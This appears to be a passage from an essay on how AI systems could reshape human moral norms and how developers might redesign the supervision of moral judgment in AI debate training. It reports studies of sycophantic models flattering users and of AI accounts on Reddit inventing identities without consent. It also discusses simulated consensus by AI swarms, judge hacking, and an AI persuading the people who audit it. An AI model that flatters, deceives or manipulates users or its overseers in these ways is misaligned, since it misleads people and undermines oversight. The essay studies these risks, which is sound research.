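Most evidence on how AI systems affect people's view of their own conduct concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

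The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI model or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model scored themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all and reaches the same conclusion.

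Part of the difference may have come from the other model. If it questioned people's conduct, it may have made them less sure of themselves, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of flattery. The study also recorded what people intended to do, not whether they apologized. Flattery mainly changes whether people think they have met a standard. A man who hears that he was right to let a friend down may still believe that people should keep their promises. If millions of people hear such excuses, the standard itself might loosen, but these experiments could not show that.

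Developers have little commercial reason to build a system that shames its users. In one study, people rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Shame also requires someone whose contempt matters, and it isn't obvious that anyone feels ashamed in front of a chatbot.

An AI system can make people stricter as well as more lenient, though perhaps by arguing rather than shaming. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above the middle of the scale and raise those below it. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only 26 people gave, rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7.

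A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people rate something twice. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations, but they started at an average of about 5.4, so they had little room to show such a drift. The researchers report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but assigning the direction at random would have been more convincing.

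### Borrowing a trusted identity

A chatbot can pretend to belong to a group, and so gain the standing that Tam says outsiders lack.

Researchers tried something similar on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They ran AI accounts that invented identities and profiled users without their consent. They told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the public in April. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the comments to see how the accounts used identity to claim authority. It is good evidence that AI systems can use this tactic in a real community without permission. To find out whether the invented identities persuaded anyone, researchers would have to compare the same arguments with and without them.

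Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 he had agreed to pay or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system, but followed both to about the same extent.

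The study therefore detected no advantage in presenting the AI as a philosopher with a doctorate. But a philosopher is still a stranger, and the end of duelling suggests that people care more about what their peers think. An AI posing as a peer, such as a fellow officer or a member of the same congregation, would be more worrying, and the experiment did not test this.

### Simulating a consensus

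Many false identities can make an opinion look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of cooperating AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate agreement, though they do not measure this danger. The experiment in Riyadh gives some reason to take it seriously, because a single true figure about their neighbors' opinions affected what husbands did, even though they had no way to check it.

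A small number of false accounts may be enough to mislead people when most of them keep quiet. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 members of an online community favor a new norm and 700 oppose it. If everyone posted, someone would need 400 false accounts to make the two sides look equal. If only one in ten members on each side posts, 30 people post in favor and 70 post against, so 40 false accounts are enough.

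Small groups of AI agents can also change what other AI agents do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose from a set of names (in one version, the letters Q and M) and succeeded when they chose the same one. The groups settled on a shared name by themselves. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The smallest number of these agents that could overturn the convention varied from model to model.

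This resembles a committed minority overturning a custom, but an agent loses nothing by switching from Q to M, whereas the first family to give up footbinding risked their daughter's marriage prospects. The agents may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that experiments on humans have also found tipping points, but cautions that language-model agents behave inconsistently and show their own biases in social simulations.

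Groups that mix people and AI agents are more informative. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents repeatedly played a game that required them to describe things to each other. The researchers varied the share of agents. A few agents adapted to the people and helped them agree. With a more even mixture, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement became harder. When most of the group were agents, the group agreed strongly again, but on conventions that came from the agents. This happened without deception or argument. However, these conventions were ways of describing things, which people give up more easily than moral views.

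People may go along with a group even when they know that an AI system belongs to it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one programmed player decided over ten rounds how much to pay into a common fund that benefited them all. The group's behavior predicted cooperation, but labelling the programmed player as AI did not, although the researchers had expected the label to reduce cooperation. Players saw only anonymous totals, so nobody could admire or despise a particular player. The result therefore concerns following a group and leaves open whether an AI player's disapproval would bother people.

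Other research on conformity is mixed. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots than to other people on simple perceptual tasks, but are more inclined to treat robots as a source of information when a task is uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions. Moral questions are often uncertain too. But a study the paper cites found that people discussing social issues treated several AI agents as mere search tools and did not think the agents' agreement made an answer more reliable. A simulated consensus would presumably influence people more if they believed its members were human.

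### Giving everyone the same advice

An AI system might change a norm without disguise or pressure if enough people asked it the same question. Suppose half the people in a town ask whether they may break a promise to attend a friend's birthday party so they can go to a concert, and the system tells all of them to go to the concert. Their friends may start to expect people to break such promises, and the custom of keeping them would weaken even though nobody had argued against it.

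People seem to accept moral advice without reasons. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 663 people answered a dilemma, read an AI system's recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. Some also read what the researchers considered good reasons, such as what the extra $100 for the laptop could pay for. Others read only the recommendation and a restatement of the problem. Together, these two groups moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between them. A third group read absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and moved about 7 points away from the selfish option.

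Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow such advice if it seems good enough. That is a reasonable reading, but the good reasons supported a selfish choice, and people in the earlier experiment had rated selfish advice poorly. Reasons for a better choice might have influenced people more than the recommendation alone.

The direction of the advice also matters. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared an AI model that favored duties and rules with one that favored the best overall results. With the first model, users' average score for rule-based thinking rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was 0.37 at a later measurement. With the second, the average score for results-based thinking rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was later 0.44. Each model changed the other score much less.

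These experiments measured what individuals thought, but a norm also depends on what people expect of each other. Private advice may not change those expectations, because a person who gets it doesn't know who else did. However, a system could easily tell every user that "most people now go to the concert", and repeating this could make it true even if it was false at first.

Whoever controls the system would then have an unusual kind of influence. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could sway public disputes by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

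### How a changed norm reaches the judge

People whose views an AI system has changed may later judge debates, rate its answers or write the text that trains the next model. If they have come to find a practice shameful, they will tend to rule against it, and training will reward the system for condemning it. The system then passes that view on to more people. This can happen without either debater misleading anyone. Because the judge's views changed before the debate began, a reviewer who checks the transcript for judge hacking may find no sign of it.

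A simple model shows how much a small push could matter. Suppose 48% of people find it shameful to buy pork from farms that use sow crates, and that developers draw their judges from the public. Training teaches the system to take whichever side most judges favor. In each round of training and use, people move a tenth of the way towards the system's answer:

new share = share + 0.1 × (answer − share)

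where the answer is 1 if the system condemns the crate and 0 if it defends it. Now suppose that, before the first round, somebody simulates a consensus that raises the share from 48% to 52%.

| Round | No campaign | Campaign | No campaign, with fading | Campaign, with fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 43% | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% | 43% | 53% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% | 43% | 53% |

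Without fading, a push of four points determines whether 17% or 83% of people end up condemning the sow crate. If opinion had started at 52%, a similar push in the other direction would have entrenched the crate just as well. The outcome is therefore no evidence of which side was right, which is Wei Dai's complaint about status games. The developer would see the judges and the system agreeing more and more, and might take that for success.

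In the last two columns, people also lose 86% of any shift away from their original 48% in each round, roughly how much persuasion faded over ten months in the experiments with expert persuaders. Fading keeps the change small, but the campaign still determines which side ends up with the majority. By the time the campaign's effect has worn off, training has switched the system to the campaign's side, and the system's answers maintain a slight majority. If only 40% had originally condemned the crate, condemnation would have fallen from 52% to below half in one round. On these assumptions, fading protects fairly settled opinions but does little for evenly divided ones.

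The model is much simpler than any real training process, and none of the studies above followed people from persuasion through judging to a newly trained system. Cheng and colleagues did find evidence for one part of that process. People preferred AI models that flattered them, so a developer who trains on their ratings will reward more flattery, which makes people surer that they were right. Their preference did not come from a considered view that flattery is good advice. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that an AI system with aims of its own could persuade the people who audit it.

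### What could hold the effect back

Persuasion by AI fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The Hong Kong study found no fading, but it followed up after only two weeks and had far fewer participants.

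This is the best reason to doubt that a single conversation can change anyone's morals for long. It is less reassuring about repeated conversations, which the experiments did not test, or about conventions. Families that gave up footbinding together out of a passing enthusiasm could have relied on one another's example after it faded.

People also say they distrust AI systems on moral questions. University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people were averse to AI moral advisers even when the advice was identical to a human's. But distrust seems to protect people less than one would hope, since the participants who trusted the philosopher more were no more likely to follow him. The Decoder reports that in the published sycophancy study, telling people an answer came from AI did not change its effect.

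Warnings did little better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but they felt about as right as people who saw no banner and were no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small reduction in how right people felt, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

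More active preparation may help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. It cut their odds of being persuaded by an AI agent by 42%, so if half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The reduction appeared in all three of the study's scenarios, including an ethical appeal for donations. Greater resistance to AI persuasion may therefore also reduce support for good causes.

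Competition between AI systems could also limit their influence. If one model favors duties and another favors results, their users may adopt different norms, and no single norm will take hold. But this only helps where the systems disagree. The eleven models in the sycophancy study came from several rival companies, yet on average they told people they had done nothing wrong in about half of the disputes where all or most human readers had blamed the person. Companies that compete for the same users have similar reasons to flatter them, so their systems are likely to influence users in the same direction on that point.

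## How could the supervision of moral judgment be redesigned?

Developers can't stop rival companies from flattering their users, but they choose who judges their own debates, what the judges hear and what earns a reward. Changing these choices could fix several weaknesses of debate on moral questions, though every fix needs someone's moral judgment at some point.

### Juries that include the people concerned

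A developer could replace the single judge with a jury, drawing some members by lot and choosing others because the question affects them. A jury on the sow crate might include people who work in pig sheds, farmers who have given up the crate, and families with little money for meat. Voting helps when jurors make different mistakes, but the main reason to include these people, which comes from Anderson, is that they know things others miss.

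*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how people affected by a rule helped rewrite it. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys counted a patient's time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether it was unfair to the elderly and overlooked medical urgency. After many rounds of consultation, experts, patients and advocates replaced the system with a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

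A random draw will often miss the people who matter most, those affected by the practice being judged. If they make up 5% of the population, more than half of all juries of twelve would include none of them (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). A developer could reserve three seats for them, but the other nine jurors could still outvote them. Counting each group's votes separately would at least show when this happens.

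The people affected also include those who profit from the practice being judged, as slave traders did from slavery. Counting each group's votes separately helps here too, because a verdict that only the beneficiaries support deserves less trust. But somebody has to decide who the beneficiaries are, and some of those affected, such as pigs, can't serve on a jury.

A varied jury can also contradict itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey of how researchers test the moral competence of AI models, warn that a population's combined judgments can be inconsistent even when each person's are not. Suppose three jurors agree that the crate is wrong only if it causes severe distress and that distress outweighs the saving:

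| Juror | Does the crate cause severe distress? | Would severe distress outweigh the saving? | Is the crate wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the developer uses amplification and puts the two smaller questions to the jury, the combined answer is that the crate is wrong, but if the jury votes on the whole debate, the verdict is that it is permissible. The same three people have given opposite rewards, and the developer cannot tell from their opinions which procedure to use.

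Simulating the jurors could help developers collect the thousands of verdicts that training may need, but simulated jurors might agree too readily and hide the disagreement that a varied jury is supposed to reveal. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) is evidence of this risk. Developers could compare human and simulated juries on a random sample of debates, then use simulated juries only for the kinds of question on which both split in the same way.

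### Hiding who is speaking

A developer could also forbid debaters from claiming an identity, flattering the judge, calling a position shameful, or asserting without evidence that most people now hold it. Software would delete such passages before the jury read them. This would make it harder for debaters to win by claiming a trusted identity or inventing a consensus, much as word limits made it harder to win by writing at length.

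But identity and emotion can also be evidence. A strict filter might have kept out the African man's testimony at the School of Eloquence and the iron mask at Coachmakers Hall. Both no doubt stirred their audiences' feelings, but they also showed what slavery did to people.

Separating advocates from witnesses would meet much of this objection. An AI debater has never been on a slave ship or worked in a pig shed, so forbidding it to claim such experience takes away nothing legitimate. People who have the experience could testify in their own words, once someone had confirmed who they were, and then question the debaters. The debaters would have to answer someone with a stake in the outcome, although the judge still wouldn't. The choice of witnesses would matter a great deal, so each side should be able to call some.

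Some witnesses will want to hide their identity because they fear an employer or a neighbor. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a way to do this with 96 people in 24 groups whose members had unequal power. In one condition, minority members could privately send objections to an AI system, which paraphrased them and posted them alongside text of its own so that nobody could tell who had written what. Minority members took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI system only produced its own counterarguments, satisfaction and the group's mood improved.

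The reason may be that people disliked having a machine reword their objections, or feared the others would guess who wrote them anyway. Paraphrase can also turn moral testimony such as "you have no right to keep me" into a report that some people object, which is the loss that worried Delany. A witness who needs anonymity could keep their own words and withhold only their name.

When reviewers are unsure about a passage, they could show one jury the full debate and another the debate without that passage. If the verdicts differ, the passage mattered, but the reviewers would still have to decide whether it informed the first jury or pressured it.

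### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the verdict

Scoring debaters' reasoning could correct two problems. A debater who makes a sound case to a prejudiced judge loses, and one who wins with a false claim about commerce gets the full reward. The most developed attempt to score moral reasoning is *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria for judging how an AI model reasons about them. In one dilemma, the user asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care.

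Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might concern whether the model's reasoning identifies a relevant consideration, explains how considerations bear on one another or avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each list. An AI judge reads the model's reasoning and marks which criteria it meets. Scores range from 0, for reasoning that meets every negative criterion and no positive one, to 100, for the reverse.

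The researchers checked whether the criteria favored particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for an assigned conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of reasoning scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). A sample of 30 could miss a modest bias, but the result suggests that a debater could score well without guessing what the judge believes.

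The main limitation of scoring moral reasoning against written criteria is that good reasoning for either conclusion can earn the same score, so a system can't learn from the score which conclusion is right. This suits dilemmas on which reasonable people differ. But the slave trade looked like such a dilemma to some Londoners in 1788, and a list of criteria from that year might have given points for a careful account of the merchants' losses. Supporters can reply that a verdict from 1788 would have had the same bias, but that critics can see the bias in written criteria and object to it.

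The 14 models the researchers tested in 2025 met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48% of those on explaining how considerations fit together. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages than its table.) Scores on the dilemmas barely correlated with scores on mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so developers can't assume that a model skilled in those areas will also handle moral dilemmas well.

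Training on such scores would invite judge hacking. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, and the researchers suspect this was because it wrote out more steps and so touched on more criteria. They therefore also report scores adjusted for length. The AI judge's agreement with human experts scored about 76 out of 100, which leaves many errors for a debater to exploit.

A system could also learn to give the expected reasons for an answer it reached in some other way. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none examined whether the justification had actually produced the verdict. One test would be to change a fact the model cites as decisive. If the model's stated reason that keeping a sow in a crate is wrong is that she can't turn around, but it gives the same verdict on a crate in which she can, the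 stated reason was not the whole reason for the verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that 52 of the papers compared models' verdicts with a reference answer. They think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. They also want to collect examples of good moral reasoning, train a model to recognize it, and use that model's ratings as a reward. This is sensible for ordinary disagreements, but when nearly everyone accepts a practice, the acceptable range may leave out the right answer.

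They add that nearly every study gives the model a case in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts, and they compare picking out those facts to doing 99% of the work. Debate has the same gap, since somebody must notice that sow crates raise a moral question before a debate about them can start. Rewarding models for spotting moral problems in ordinary records, such as a farm's accounts, would help fill that gap.

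### Helping a group find common ground

In a debate one side must lose, whereas the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, looks for a statement the whole group can endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

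Each member of a group of about five people writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these to produce revised statements for another vote.

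Participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were members of the public, not professionals, who had some training and could earn a bonus for winning. Among groups that used the system, the larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together.

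On average, the system gave the minority view at least as much weight as its share of the group. That share was 29%, and the view's weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. People's own opinions still tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of the discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

This could help most where a moral answer consists of terms that a community can accept. It could also reduce pluralistic ignorance, because people write in private and then learn what the others would endorse. Families who secretly disliked footbinding might have learned this way that others disliked it too.

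But a group of slaveholders could find common ground too, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed or harmful opinions may produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe the further objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that maximizes consensus may work against the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can set out a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. This is a good defense of the statements, but a developer who rewards endorsement will still get whatever people endorse.

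Later work gives more reason to distinguish agreement from correctness. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator sent roughly 60% more messages agreeing with a proposed choice, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. Neither number measures whether they chose better. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take so much time. This saves effort, but people who don't take part can't learn from one another or reject an answer face to face.

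The 2026 paper on AI mediation also considers groups too large for anyone to check the result. It suggests using debate and splitting the task into smaller parts to help with checking, so debate might help supervise the system meant to improve on it. One plan would seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement produced at each stage. But if each stage simply followed its majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 residents, even if the other 784 opposed it.

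### Fitting in with local norms

All these proposals are still meant to find a good answer to a moral question. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that AI developers should look for one set of values behind people's disagreements. They think societies hold together because they have ways of managing conflict among members who want different things. On this view, an AI system should behave as its setting requires, as people do when they speak differently at home and at work.

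Leibo and colleagues define a norm by its sanctions, meaning words or acts that convey approval or disapproval. A behavior is normative if strangers in a community conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as laws. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone while talking, and people follow them without being able to state them. Leibo and colleagues hold that argument seldom overcomes implicit norms, though a new law may do so over time. They would like communities to customize their own AI systems instead of sharing one.

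This account includes the social expectations that a debate leaves out. A system that understood social sanctions could tell a Chinese family how the neighbors would react if the family left a daughter's feet unbound, and why a pledge might protect her.

Suppose a reformer in a slaveholding colony in 1750 asks such a system whether to denounce a neighbor who owns slaves. The neighbor faces no disapproval, but the reformer would lose friends and customers for speaking out. A system fitted to those sanctions would advise the reformer to keep quiet. Leibo and colleagues also hold that to call something moral is to assert that the community "approves of X and disapproves of not X". On that account, "slavery is immoral" would have been false in the colony.

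They have several replies. They themselves name slavery as a practice that people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent, and they deny that "appropriate" means "morally good". Their theory also has room for the reformer, because moral language is itself a sanction. By denouncing the neighbor, the reformer helps start a new pattern of disapproval, which others may join as joining becomes easier. Communities also overlap, so a system that a Quaker meeting had customized after 1761 could have treated slaveholding as unacceptable while the colony around it did not. Many local systems might protect such dissent better than one system for everybody.

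The enslaved, however, would have had no system of their own, and a system on a plantation would have learned the owner's norms. Leibo and colleagues say that a society must keep the losers of each decision engaged. That would condemn slavery if the enslaved counted among the losers, but under the colony's sanctions they did not. The guiding question for Leibo and colleagues is how we can live together, and local norms can't settle who "we" are when people are fighting about that. A developer could add a rule that no system may help to enforce a norm on people who can neither contest it nor leave. That rule would be the developer's own moral judgment, and many communities in 1750 would have called it inappropriate.

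### Restraint

Even if no method can show that a moral verdict is right, developers can still limit the damage from a wrong one. The simplest precaution is to treat verdicts as provisional. A system could report that a jury split 52 to 48, give the date and the main reasons on each side, and put the question to new jurors later.

In the earlier model of how changed norms reach the judge, reporting a 52% majority as 0.52 instead of 1 would stop the system from shifting public opinion, because its answer would match what people already thought. But a system in 1750 would have reported overwhelming support for slavery, and in the model its reports would have neither strengthened nor weakened that support.

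Developers could also record judges' standards by keeping the transcripts, votes and reasons, and by training a model to predict how those judges would rule. Suppose one year's judges rule against the crate in 48% of debates, and three years later new judges rule against it in 63% of new debates. The developer runs the old model on the new debates, and it predicts that the old judges would have ruled against the crate in 51% of them. Three points of the change then come from different arguments and twelve from different judges. The model may fail on arguments unlike any the old judges heard, so the new judges should also rule on some of the old transcripts.

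Such a record can show that moral judgments have changed, but not whether the change is corruption or progress. It would have raised an alarm when Coachmakers Hall came to support abolition in fourteen months. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, for example into whether people who don't use the system changed their minds as much as those who do. Small shifts are also hard to detect. The campaign in the earlier model moved opinion by four points, and even with 1,200 judges in each sample, a real shift of that size would be statistically significant by the usual standard only about half the time.

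Finally, developers could agree not to train any system to change public norms. Rewards would never depend on whether users changed their moral views, and companies would not use their systems to run moral campaigns. One objection is that this rule would have barred an AI system from campaigning against slavery. That is a real loss, but people could still campaign, and the rule would also stop whoever controls a system from using it to promote worse norms.

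A ban on training AI systems to persuade is harder to apply than it sounds, because a system can change opinions without being trained to. Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine only to write statements that people would endorse. Yet after a representative sample of 200 people in the United Kingdom used it, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused such shifts, which may have come from good discussion. The ban should therefore come with measurements of what users believe before and after using a system.

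### The sow crate, from question to reward

A combined design might start by separating the question of whether the crate is wrong from the question of what one farm should do while its competitors keep using it. The developer takes the first question and lets each side call witnesses, such as a farm worker, a vet and a farmer who has switched to pens. Researchers also report which type of housing sows choose when they can. Alice defends the crate and Bob opposes it, under the rules against invented identities and claims of consensus. Half the jurors hear Alice first, and the other half hear Bob first.

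Three panels of twenty jurors state the chance that the crate is wrong before and after the debate. With invented numbers:

| Panel | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lot | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| People who work on pig farms | 20% | 25% | 1.33 |
| Vets and welfare inspectors | 60% | 75% | 2 |

This design rewards debaters for how much they change jurors' opinions, so Bob gets credit for moving people who started far from his side. Rewarding the verdict would produce a tie, because the final opinions average 50%. The three multipliers have a geometric mean of about 1.59, so Bob's jury score is 1.59 / (1 + 1.59), or 0.61, and Alice's is 0.39. Reviewers also score the reasoning against written criteria and give Bob 0.70 and Alice 0.66. Each debater's reward is the average of the two scores, which is 0.66 for Bob and 0.52 for Alice. The developer files the transcript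 and the votes in the drift record, and the trained system tells users how the panels split.

Rewarding changes in jurors' views carries its own risk because it gives debaters an incentive to be persuasive, which the filter and the criteria for reasoning have to limit. The method also suits disputed questions better than settled ones, because jurors who are already nearly certain of the right answer can't move much closer to it.

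The jurors' starting values still matter, even though their starting odds now matter less. A juror who thinks a sow's distress counts for nothing has no reason to change their odds, however well Bob proves that the sow suffers. If all the jurors on the three panels held this view, each debater's jury score would be 0.50, and Bob would lead by only 0.60 to 0.58. If the people who wrote the criteria also held it and gave no points for considering the sow, Bob's reasoning score might fall to 0.62, and Alice would win by 0.58 to 0.56. The drift record would show nothing unusual, because nobody's standards would have changed.
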